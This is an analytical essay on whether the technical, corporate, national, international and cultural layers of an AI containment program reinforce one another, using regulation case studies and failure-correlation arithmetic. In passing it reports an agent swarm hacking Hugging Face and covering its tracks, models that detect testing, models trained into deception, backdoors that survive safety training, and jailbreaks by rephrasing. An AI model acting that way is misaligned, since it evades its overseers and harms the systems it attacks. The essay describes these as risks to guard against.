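# Whether the layers of an AI containment program reinforce or undermine each other

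## The containment program and the claim that its layers support each other

Containment of artificial intelligence means keeping it under human control, which includes being able to limit, slow or stop its development and spread. The term also applies to other powerful technologies, such as engineered organisms. No single measure seems sufficient, so containment programs combine several kinds of safeguards. Engineers test models and try to make them safe to switch off. Companies adopt rules of conduct, legislatures pass laws, and governments make agreements with one another. Engineers and the wider public also form habits and expectations about what developers may do.

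Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, published one such program in 2023 in *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar. It has ten steps, and the tenth is that the other nine should strengthen one another. Measures that are each sound alone can still fail as a program if they interfere with each other, and someone who checks them one at a time will miss the problem. For example, secrecy that protects a dangerous model from thieves may also keep outsiders from learning how dangerous it is, and a law against cartels may stop rival companies from agreeing to slow down.

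### What Suleyman means by containment

Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, an excerpt from the book on its publisher's site, describes containment as an "overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", both during development and after people start using them. In some cases, this includes preventing a technology from spreading in the first place. He argues that containment is needed because inventors lose control of their inventions soon after releasing them. Gutenberg printed Bibles to earn money, but his press contributed to the Reformation, and the makers of refrigerators didn't intend to damage the ozone layer. Suleyman thinks the need for containment grows as technologies become more powerful, because their unintended effects can be worse.

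In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman also defines containment as a set of "interlinked and mutually reinforcing technical, cultural, legal, and political ..." by which society keeps control of technology. This definition is easily confused with the other one, but it makes the claim that the layers of a containment program reinforce each other true by definition, since safeguards that clashed would not count as containment. To test that claim, it is better to treat containment as an ability, which leaves open whether the layers reinforce each other.

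Suleyman arrives at containment by ruling out the alternatives, according to Diplomatic Courier's *keeping ais in their box*. He thinks halting technological progress is neither feasible nor practical, and that letting it run unchecked would bring the harms he warns about. The remaining option is to contain it through a series of policies. A review from NDU Press (2025), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, lists four features that he says make AI and synthetic biology hard to contain: they serve almost any purpose, improve very fast, let a small group have an outsized effect, and are increasingly autonomous.

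Containment has a poor historical record too. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*, a digest of the book, lists resistance to the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a weaving device), and efforts by the Tokugawa shogunate in Japan and the Qianlong emperor in China to keep foreign technology out. All of these failed in the long run. Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, a review for the journal Issues in Science and Technology, estimate that three quarters of the book is devoted to arguing that containment is not possible. The next-to-last chapter is then titled "Containment Must Be Possible", and the last one presents the ten steps.

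### Ten steps in five layers

Suleyman pictures the steps as concentric circles. The innermost covers the fairly small number of people who develop the technology, and each further circle involves more of society. To see how the safeguards affect one another, it helps to group the steps into layers of safeguards, each run by one kind of actor. The five layers are technical, corporate, national, international and cultural.

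| Step | What Suleyman asks for | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | An "Apollo program" of safety research, a legal minimum for safety in company research budgets, a dependable off switch | Technical |
| 2. Audits | Access for testers, who attack models under controlled conditions to learn how they fail | Technical |
| 3. Choke points | Pressure on narrow points of the supply chain, to slow development and buy time | National |
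| 4. Makers | Developers who build in controls from the start, and critics who learn to build | Corporate |
| 5. Businesses | Company structures that tie profit to a social purpose | Corporate |
| 6. Government | States that build technology themselves, license the most capable systems and keep track of harms | National |
| 7. Alliances | A counterpart to the nuclear treaties, with an international audit authority | International |
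| 8. Culture | Engineers who share failures quickly and lean toward caution | Cultural |
| 9. Movements | Public pressure on every other part of the program | Cultural |
| 10. Coherence | Harmony among all of the above | All five |

Some measures don't fit neatly into one layer. Audits count as technical because they consist mainly of testing, but testers need a company to give them access, and eventually they will probably need a law that requires it. Choke points are harder to place. A choke point is a stage of the AI supply chain with so few suppliers that control over it can slow others. Advanced chips are the standard example. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. These are all businesses, but it takes a government to turn the world's dependence on them into a policy, usually through an export control,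 a rule that restricts selling chips, chip-making tools or AI models to foreigners or giving them access. Choke points therefore belong in the national layer, though they have consequences abroad.

Several of the steps have little purpose except to support others. Mitcham and Fuchs relate that Suleyman wants audits because safety measures will struggle to work if nobody can verify them. Choke points are an even clearer case, because slowing a rival's chip supply gains time but makes no model safer. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes the book on how to use that time: testing the off switch, building better defensive technology, strengthening the state, or just getting a bill through the legislature. The delay achieves very little if the other layers do none of this.

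Coherence, the tenth step, differs from the others on the list because it adds no safeguard. Suleyman asks there that containment be a "virtuous circle of mutual reinforcing measures" rather than a "gap-filled cacophony of competing programs". He sees the present roughly as the latter. Business Monthly quotes him on "hundreds of distant programs across distant parts of the technosphere", which he considers well-meaning but improvised, and he expects them to fail because they have no overall plan. He is therefore both claiming that the measures can reinforce each other and demanding that somebody make sure they do.

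The layers will not automatically support each other, even on paper. The eighth step is for engineers to share their failures. Yet in a passage that P2P Foundation reproduces, Suleyman also writes that "complete openness will push humanity off the narrow path", and he accepts that some censorship may follow, possibly across borders. The two positions are compatible, since a company can publish an account of an accident without publishing the model that caused it. But the program still needs a limit on openness, and Suleyman admits that he is not always sure where the right balance lies.

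"Virtuous circle" needs a more precise definition before it can be tested. Two layers reinforce each other when together they reduce risk by more than their separate effects multiplied would predict. They overlap when together they reduce risk more than either does alone, but by less than that prediction. One layer undermines another when adding it leaves risk higher than it would be with the other layer alone. Suleyman is claiming reinforcement, which is a stronger claim than that two locks are better than one, since the latter is also true of overlapping layers. Layers can also be exposed to shared failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once, even when none of them interferes with another.

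### The missing "we"

Mitcham and Fuchs find many of Suleyman's proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic", and much of their complaint is about who is supposed to carry them out. Suleyman writes throughout of what "we" must do, but the reviewers note that "we" variously means Suleyman and Bhaskar, AI researchers and entrepreneurs, scientists and engineers in general, the West, and all of humanity. These groups have very different powers. Researchers can redesign a test but cannot ratify a treaty, and humanity as a whole has no institution that could do either.

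Suleyman saw the problem himself. He writes that people who work in technology, himself included, like to argue that because we build it, we can fix the problems it creates. He objects that "there is no functional 'we' here", and that talk of a grand "we" is at present meaningless. His answer is "let's build one". In the ninth step, movements, popular pressure is supposed to create this collective actor. The step is therefore more important than its place near the end of the list suggests, because the other steps assume that the actor already exists.

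The reviewers doubt that it can. They challenge the idea of an "Apollo program" for AI safety by citing the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between "the moon and the ghetto", that is, between landing a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. Apollo had one target and one government behind it, but they argue that an international safety program would be a wicked problem of the highest order even if it were funded. They acknowledge that recent moves in the European Parliament and the US Congress look like attempts at the government and alliance steps. But they question whether leadership from Europe or America is enough to set global rules, and whether any state or international body could detect and prevent dangerous development everywhere else.

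This objection is strongest against coherence. Most of the other steps have at least a weak owner. Laboratories run safety tests, boards choose company structures, and legislatures pass laws. But nobody is responsible for noticing that a competition rule blocks a safety pact or that an export control has harmed a negotiation. A defender of Suleyman could reply that layers may come to support one another without a coordinator, if each actor's own interests happen to push that way. The plan's logic does not settle whether this happens, so the evidence has to come from cases.

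### The same idea in 2026

Suleyman's division at Microsoft has since drafted rules for the company's own models. It released the 37-page draft, *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026), for public comment on 14 September 2026. Microsoft intends the code to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Under the draft, a Microsoft model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to a Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The rule about failure addresses the worry that an AI will go to dangerous lengths to finish a task, because a model that breaks the code to finish has still failed. *Microsoft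 floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) adds that models may not hide their reasoning.

The draft uses the book's vocabulary. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes Microsoft as counting "containing, controlling, and aligning" superintelligent AI, meaning systems that outperform people at most tasks, among the greatest challenges humanity has faced. The code belongs to two layers. It is corporate because it is a company's published rules, and it will also become a technical safeguard once Microsoft trains its models on it, which Suleyman told Reuters will follow a six-week consultation. The code governs the model's behavior, so it differs from a safety framework, which is a developer's published rules for how the company itself will test its models and what it will do when they prove dangerous.

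A code of this kind binds at most one company, and Suleyman used the occasion to call for coordination between laboratories. In July 2026 a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks. Suleyman called this a warning shot and told Reuters that the laboratories should now coordinate. He told Fortune that this means disclosing to responsible third parties how capable one's models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). He said the obstacles were finding a neutral third party, deciding what it would do inside a company, setting a start date, and settling the details with regulators. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had hinted at days before.

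His tone was sharper by late November. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that he told the news site Axios, "if we can't align it we should not build it", and that he thought developers should stop entirely in that case. Although he had earlier dismissed a halt to progress as impractical, this position fits reasonably well with his definition of containment, which had included the ability to close a technology down from the start.

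Two days before Microsoft released its draft, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Amodei argues for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He says training and technical progress would continue. He changed his mind partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because of the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm just as badly aligned but more capable could take over the internet.

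His plan has three steps:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require other frontier developers to match it.
- Democratic coordination: frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
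- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with due attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The plan starts at the corporate layer, then brings in the national layer and ends at the international one. Its steps also support each other. Amodei says that they need not come in strict order, but he calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. Rivals who cannot check on each other have less reason to slow down, so a safeguard inside each company would make an agreement between companies easier to keep. Like Suleyman on choke points, Amodei values delay for what others can do in that time. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He argues that an extra year or two of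 research now could greatly reduce the risk.

By 30 November, when Amodei (2026) reviewed progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had backed similar steps across the industry in an accord on superintelligence. Amodei now wanted legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He also restated global coordination as working with China on safety while the United States maintains export controls, a combination that rests on his view of the American lead. Export controls often come with a national security framing, which treats AI chiefly as a matter of state power and protection from rivals. His plan would therefore require the United States to treat China as both a rival and a partner.

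Amodei's title opens with the same pronoun that troubled Mitcham and Fuchs. Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favorably to the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, then asks who should do the pacing and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Mitcham and Fuchs doubted that anybody could run a containment program, while Karpf distrusts the people who have volunteered. Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory and to pass laws on pacing, so he is not proposing that companies regulate themselves alone, but he does want them to start before those laws exist.

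## What it means for one layer to reinforce or undermine another

Amodei values embedded evaluators mainly because they would let rival companies check on each other. An evaluator can make that possible without ever finding a dangerous model. An evaluator who finds a dangerous model that the company's own tests missed helps in a different way. Layers can also harm each other in more than one way. These effects show up differently in the evidence, so it helps to separate them before counting any case for or against Suleyman.

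### How layers help and harm each other

A layer acts as a backup when it catches what another layer has missed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a model trained to be safe, filters on its inputs and outputs, and a monitor on the content. If a user tricks the model into writing instructions for a crime, the output filter may still block them. Engineers call this layering defence in depth. The report extends the term to organizational and societal measures, and compares the approach to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. In this broad sense, controls on the materials for a biological weapon are a backup when an AI model gives help it should have refused.

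One layer supports another when it provides something the other needs in order to work, such as information, authority, time or a motive. Gunningham and Sinclair give an example of authority from nuclear power in *Designing Smart Regulation*, a condensed chapter from a 1998 book on environmental regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police their own industry. It tried education, peer pressure and shaming, but some plants ignored all of it. After five years, the institute turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency with the power to close a plant. In *Smart regulation* (2017), Gunningham and Sinclair credit the scheme's success to the agency's role as the "gorilla in the closet". The institute was still in the best position to do the milder, everyday enforcement, but it needed the agency's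 authority behind it.

The same paper has examples of one layer supplying another with information or motive. When the US government made firms disclose their toxic emissions, investors got the information they had lacked to take pollution into account in share prices. New Zealand's government made voluntary agreements with industry on greenhouse gases and announced a carbon tax that would apply if firms missed their targets, which gave the firms a reason to keep their word. In Suleyman's plan, choke points give the other layers time.

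A backup matters only when something else fails, while a support helps something else work and may prevent nothing by itself. According to a UK government study of environmental policy, a tough standard achieves less when the people it affects don't know about it or lack the capacity to comply. A campaign to inform them would not clean up a river without the standard, but it could determine whether the standard works.

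Layers can undermine each other in three ways. First, one layer may remove a condition that another needs. For example, human overseers depend on a model's honest answers, but Bengio and colleagues report that too much training for human approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic. Overseers can then rely less on the model to warn them of problems.

One layer may also draw effort away from another. Gunningham and Sinclair warn against a "kitchen sink" approach that uses every available measure, because firms can comply with only so many requirements and public money is limited. For example, a safety team that spends half the year on paperwork for several regulators has only six months left for testing.

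A layer may also provoke a reaction that defeats another layer. Gunningham and Sinclair expect heavy coercion to cause resentment and resistance, and companies can leave. If a strict national law drives developers to a more lenient country, the first country's inspectors can no longer inspect them.

Often the damage is partial, and the second layer is still worth having, though less than it would be without the damage. Telling this apart from undermining requires a measure.

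### A numerical test

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 40% with no safeguard, and 20% with either safeguard A or safeguard B alone. (The figures are invented.) Each safeguard halves the risk. If the two work independently, B should also halve whatever risk A has left:

40% × (20/40) × (20/40) = 10%

The actual risk with both in place can then be compared with this prediction.

| Risk with both safeguards | Verdict | How it can come about |
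|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | They reinforce each other | B is especially good at stopping what A misses, or one makes the other work better |
| 10% | They are independent | B works equally well with or without A |
| Between 10% and 20% | They overlap | B mostly stops what A would have stopped anyway, or one partly hampers the other |
| 20% | The second adds nothing | B stops only what A already stops |
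| Above 20% | Adding one undermines the other | One damages the other, or the pair creates a new danger |

A 15% risk of catastrophe is still a success when the prediction was 10%, because A alone would leave the risk at 20%. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, 40 of which end in catastrophe if nobody installs a safeguard. A prevents 20 of these catastrophes, and so does B. If B prevents the same 20 as A, 20 remain. If it prevents 10 of the same ones and 10 others, 10 remain. If it prevents the 20 that A misses, none remain. In all three cases A still prevents its 20, so adding B cannot make things worse, and overlap can make B redundant without undermining A. For the layers to undermine each other, A would have to fail in some future where it used to succeed, or the two together would have to cause a catastrophe in one of the 60 futures that were safe. The total could exceed 20 only through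 such damage.

Drug researchers use the same calculation, which they call Bliss independence, and their terms can cause the same confusion. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* gives the example of two drugs that each hold a tumor to 40% of its untreated growth. Under Bliss independence, the two together should hold it to 16%. Researchers call the pair synergistic if the tumor grows less than that and antagonistic if it grows more. A pair that holds the tumor to 25% is therefore called antagonistic, even though it does better than either drug alone. *Drug Combinations*, another review of such methods, adds a term for the correlation between susceptibility to one drug and susceptibility to the other. With full correlation, the combination does exactly as well as the stronger drug alone.

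The prediction of 10% depends on measuring each safeguard by the proportion by which it cuts risk. One could instead count percentage points. Each safeguard alone removes 20 points, so two together should remove 40 and leave no risk. No pair could then beat the prediction, and a pair that cut the risk to 1% would fall short of it. With stronger safeguards, subtracting points can give an impossible result. If A and B each cut the risk from 40% to 10%, subtraction predicts a joint risk of minus 20%, while multiplying the proportions predicts 2.5%.

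The choice of scale can reverse the conclusion drawn from real data. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give an example from lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding the separate effects predicts a risk of about 1.5%, so the actual risk was far higher than expected. Multiplying them predicts a risk 52 times the baseline, but the actual risk was 41 times the baseline, so it was lower than expected. VanderWeele and Knol also point out that when two factors both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, apply the same point to trials in which patients receive one treatment, another, both or neither. Saying that two layers "interact" is therefore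 nearly meaningless without naming the scale.

VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales, and they have a good argument for differences. Suppose a drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is the same, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second, so anyone with a limited budget should compare percentage-point differences. The same applies to safeguards. In the example above, B removes 20 points of risk alone but 10 when added to an independent A. Even if A and B reinforce each other and bring the risk down to 8%, adding B to A removes only 12 points. A government that can afford only one new layer should consider how many points that layer would remove.

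Suleyman's claim is about whether the layers make each other work better. Ratios are the right measure for that, because they show whether B cuts a larger or smaller share of the risk when A is in place than it does alone. The most important line in the table, where adding B raises the risk above its level with A alone, holds whether the change is measured in points or ratios.

Nobody has these four numbers for AI. Bengio and colleagues note that developers' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Evidence from real cases will mostly show whether a safeguard achieved more or less once another was in place. Even exact figures would not identify the mechanism. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of guidelines for medical researchers, cautions that neither scale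 points to a particular biological mechanism. A joint risk of 5% could come from two backups with complementary gaps or from one layer supplying what the other lacked, and only the details of the case can show which.

### Four kinds of policy mix

The 1998 book by Gunningham, Grabosky and Sinclair dealt with a similar problem in environmental policy. Governments had long treated regulations, taxes and voluntary schemes as alternatives, and few people had studied what happens when they operate together. The resulting typology separates mixes of policies that are complementary, mixes that are incompatible, mixes whose effect depends on the order in which the policies are used, and mixes whose effect depends on context. Gunningham and Sinclair give examples of each.

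Voluntary effort and a legal minimum are complementary. In its 33/50 program, the US Environmental Protection Agency encouraged firms to cut their releases of toxic chemicals further than the law required, often at substantial cost. The existing limits remained in force, so firms that stayed out could not take advantage of the others' cuts by polluting more. The mix works because the two measures apply to different levels of behavior. If both had called for the same cuts, Gunningham and Sinclair would expect duplication at best.

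A carbon tax and a mandatory energy-efficiency standard are incompatible. The tax is meant to let firms that can cut emissions cheaply cut a lot, while others pay the tax instead. The standard removes that choice by making firms cut even where it is expensive. Gunningham and Sinclair allow an exception for local pollution, such as farm chemicals that run into a particular river, where a minimum standard may be worth the loss of efficiency.

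Whether two measures reinforce each other can depend on their order. To phase out HCFCs, a group of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, Australia began with a voluntary industry scheme and held a system of tradable quotas in reserve. Parliament had already passed the law, so the quotas would take effect automatically if the industry missed its targets. They would start with some margin left before Australia breached its obligations under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone. The two schemes might have clashed if Australia had imposed them together, because quotas leave little for a voluntary scheme to do. Because the voluntary scheme came first, the threat of quotas gave firms a reason to make it work.

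How other mixes work together depends on context. Australia also had voluntary agreements with industry to reduce greenhouse gases, while generous tax subsidies for diesel encouraged firms to burn more of it. Voluntary agreements and fuel taxation don't inherently conflict, so the remedy was to remove the subsidy and keep the agreements.

The typology doesn't fully match the numerical test. Gunningham and Sinclair judge a mix by its cost as well as its results, so they call the tax and the standard counterproductive even if emissions fall. Under the definitions here, a wasteful pair of layers only overlaps, unless the waste deprives another safeguard of resources and risk rises.

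A bigger difference is that an environment ministry can often choose both measures in a mix, whereas a different party controls each layer of AI containment. Even single governments have chosen badly. In their 2017 chapter, Gunningham and Sinclair complain that policymakers adopted the phrase "smart regulation" and then picked a "grab bag" of tools that suited their political rhetoric. They also acknowledge critics who find that the theory neglects institutions and regulation's ability to adapt. For AI, the typology is useful mainly as a warning that a clash can come from the measures themselves, their timing or a third policy, and that each cause needs a different fix.

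### Two hard cases for the definitions

Suppose a company secures its model against thieves and then admits an outside auditor. Without either measure, it faces a 20% chance of an accident and a 20% chance of a theft, and the two never coincide, so the total risk is 40%. Security alone cuts the chance of theft to 5% and the total to 25%. An audit alone cuts the chance of an accident to 15% and the total to 35%. With both, and no side effects, the total would be 20%.

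But the auditor's account gives thieves a new way in, which raises the chance of theft from 5% to 13% and brings the total to 28%. The company would have been safer with security alone, so the audit undermines security. Security still helps the audit, because the total would be 35% with the audit alone. One layer can therefore undermine another without the reverse being true, and "these two layers undermine each other" is a stronger claim because it requires both.

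If the auditor's account raises the chance of theft only to 6%, the total risk is 21%, slightly below the 21.9% that multiplication predicts. By the definition, the two layers reinforce each other even though the audit has weakened the company's security. They meet the definition because they guard against different dangers. This seems acceptable, since a containment program is meant to lower the total risk, but a good total can hide a weakness worth fixing. Perhaps the auditor could work on the company's premises, on a machine that allows no copying. The result applies to this particular form of audit, and a different design might change it.

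The other hard case is a safeguard that helps only when it comes second. Suppose the risk is 40% without safeguards and 30% with a system for reporting accidents. A licensing law alone leaves the risk at 40%, because officials don't yet know which tests a model should have to pass. If the reporting system comes first, officials learn what to test for, and adding the licensing law lowers the risk to 12%. If the licensing law comes first, companies report very little because they fear losing their licenses, and the risk falls only to 35%.

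Multiplication gives 30% for the pair. Compared with that, licensing reinforces reporting when licensing comes second and undermines it when licensing comes first. The definitions hold in this case only if "reports, then licenses" and "licenses, then reports" count as separate programs.

Gunningham and Sinclair describe a real example from South Australia, where a ban on clearing land was politically unacceptable and largely unenforceable by itself. The state therefore paid compensation to owners who were refused a permit. It withdrew the payments once opposition had largely faded, by which time the ban could work without them.

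Waiting for the right order is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait leave society exposed. Gunningham and Sinclair reject gradual escalation where the damage could be catastrophic or irreversible, because a nuclear plant may explode before the regulator learns how much pressure is enough. In such cases they would impose several measures at once.

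On the other hand, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, see value in holding some safety techniques in reserve, such as a way of training AI systems not to resist shutdown, which developers could adopt if resistance became a serious problem. That is reasonable as long as the technique is ready in advance and the warning comes before the harm. If Amodei is right about how soon a swarm could take over the internet, developers have little time to find out whether those conditions hold.

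### The argument in five premises

Suleyman's virtuous circle is an image, and he doesn't set it out as a formal argument. It can be reconstructed from five premises:

1. No layer suffices alone.
2. The layers have different weaknesses.
3. Each layer supplies something that others need.
4. Pursuing one layer does not destroy what another needs.
5. Someone keeps the layers coordinated.

Together these premises are meant to show that the layers reinforce each other. If a single layer could remove the danger, the others would add nothing. The layers back each other up well because they have different weaknesses, and they support each other through the supplies described in premise 3. Premise 4 rules out the three kinds of harm, and premise 5 is supposed to ensure that all this stays true as companies, laws and models change.

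The first premise has strong support, beginning with evidence about the technical layer. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence published before December 2025, found that users could still get harmful answers from AI models by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which found that three standard safety methods used together could fail to remove a model's backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behavior. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 gives no reason to think that the problem has been solved in newer models.

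Company rules don't close the gap. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the frameworks cover different risks and differ in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Outsiders have little information to check whether companies comply. According to Bengio and colleagues, a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious rival.

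National law can bind all the companies in a country, but major legislation usually takes years, and the best models improve from month to month. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers can now also make a model more capable by giving it more computing power while it is in use, which the threshold may miss. An AI system built in one country can also do harm in another.

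A treaty could apply across borders, but governments still have to enforce it. Gunningham and Sinclair cite Ronald Mitchell's study of oil tankers. An international treaty required states to punish deliberate oil spills, and it failed almost completely because spills were hard to detect and some governments lacked the resources or the will to enforce it. A later international rule requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water worked, in large part because private businesses helped enforce it. Shipowners depended on insurers, shipbuilders and the societies that certify ships, and these businesses had no interest in evading the rule.

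The cultural layer has the least evidence behind it. Gunningham and Sinclair consider information and voluntary effort cheap and unintrusive but unreliable on their own, especially where private and public interests differ widely. Those interests seem to differ widely in the race between AI companies.

Gunningham and Sinclair also supply the best counterexample. A ban on making a highly toxic substance may prevent its use without any other instrument. A ban on the most dangerous AI could perhaps do the same on paper, but it would have to cover every country with enough chips, and somebody would have to detect violations, so it would soon draw on the technical and international layers. Everyone who profits from AI would also have to give up a great deal. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what people must give up to make a system safe. They observe that AI systems at the level of 2010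 could not cause a catastrophe, but that "let's only build 2010-level AI" is no solution, because too many people have strong reasons to build something better.

A perfect technical solution faces a similar difficulty. Dung and Mai warn that even if researchers proved a design safe, the proof might rest on too narrow a definition of safety, or the system might perform too poorly for anyone to use. If it did perform well, someone would still have to make sure that every developer adopted it.

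So the first premise, that no layer suffices alone, holds for the layers that exist, and probably for any that governments and companies could build soon. But it doesn't show that all five layers together suffice, or that they combine well. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, and they limit their case for defence in depth mainly to accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. They think it may help less against systemic risks, such as disruption of the labor market.

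The other premises need evidence from cases, and each would fail in its own way.

Premise 2 would fail if a single cause regularly got past several layers at once. This can happen even when the layers look different on an organization chart. If the regulator, the auditor and the board all rely on the same company test, a flaw in that test defeats all three.

Premise 3 would fail if what the layers supposedly supply to each other went unused, for example if no official read the audits or no laboratory spent the time gained through export controls on safety. Read literally, the premise covers every layer, so a single layer that supplied nothing to any other would refute it. A weaker version, on which most layers supply something important, would be enough for much of what Suleyman wants.

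Evidence against premise 4 would be a case where one layer increased risk by removing a condition another layer needed, using up its resources or provoking a reaction against it. Such a case proves less if better design could have avoided the damage, as it could with the auditor's account. It would be more serious if two layers had conflicting purposes, so that any version of one strong enough to achieve its purpose would harm the other.

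Premise 5 would fail if people knew about a conflict between layers and nobody had both the power and the duty to resolve it. The premise could also be unnecessary, but showing that would require a case in which the parties settled a conflict without a coordinator.

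## How several safeguards can fail at once

Five layers protect people little better than one if the same problem defeats them all. Nuclear engineers dealt with this long before AI companies did, because nuclear plants rely on defence in depth. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes defences such as diesel generators that start automatically if a plant loses electricity from the grid, and emergency pumps that replace the cooling water if a pipe breaks and drains it.

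The psychologist James Reason compared such protections to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that protection fails. A hazard that gets through one slice usually hits solid cheese in the next, and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. Suleyman's second premise, that the layers have different weaknesses, means that the holes are in different places.

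### What a common cause does to the odds

Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent and a disaster requires all ten, the chance of disaster is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that all ten safeguards fail together or not at all, the chance is still 10% and nine of the ten add no protection. A single safeguard that failed 1% of the time would then be ten times safer than all ten together.

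Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose there are three, each fails 10% of the time, and a tenth of each one's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three. That cause then occurs 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, each safeguard fails separately at a rate of about 9.1%, which keeps its total at 10%. The chance that all three fail is therefore:

1% + 99% × 9.1% × 9.1% × 9.1% ≈ 1.1%

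If the safeguards failed independently, the chance of all of them failing at once would be 0.1%. A shared cause that accounts for only a tenth of the failures makes joint failure about eleven times as likely. It also changes which improvements are worth making.

| Change to the three safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1.07% |
| Add a fourth of the same kind | 1.01% |
| Halve how often the common cause occurs | 0.57% |
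| Add one that fails half the time, but independently of the rest | 0.54% |

The fourth safeguard barely helps, because it fails along with the others whenever the common cause occurs, while a much weaker safeguard with different weaknesses halves the risk. Dung and Mai similarly advise that, in research, developers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. Under the ratio test, this kind of common cause makes safeguards overlap but doesn't make any of them harmful.

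A figure like one in ten billion is also nearly impossible to check, because it would take about ten billion trials to expect one such failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at such low failure rates no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, so anyone who quotes such a figure has assumed independence without measuring it.

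### Evidence that separate safeguards fail together

The classic measurement comes from software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The hope is that different programmers will make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson (1986), tested this. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and they were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a million more.

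Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a California program failed on every one of those inputs. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

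Knight and Leveson blamed the shared faults on parts of the problem that were hard for everyone, not on the instructions. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. About half of the faults affected two or more programs, and the student with the most relevant professional experience made several of the same mistakes as the others.

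This was one small program, and Knight and Leveson don't conclude that the method is useless. Their data even support it, since no more than eight programs ever failed on the same input, and a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on all one million inputs. Few projects can afford 27 versions, although Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to experiment again. I expect versions written by the same model to share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

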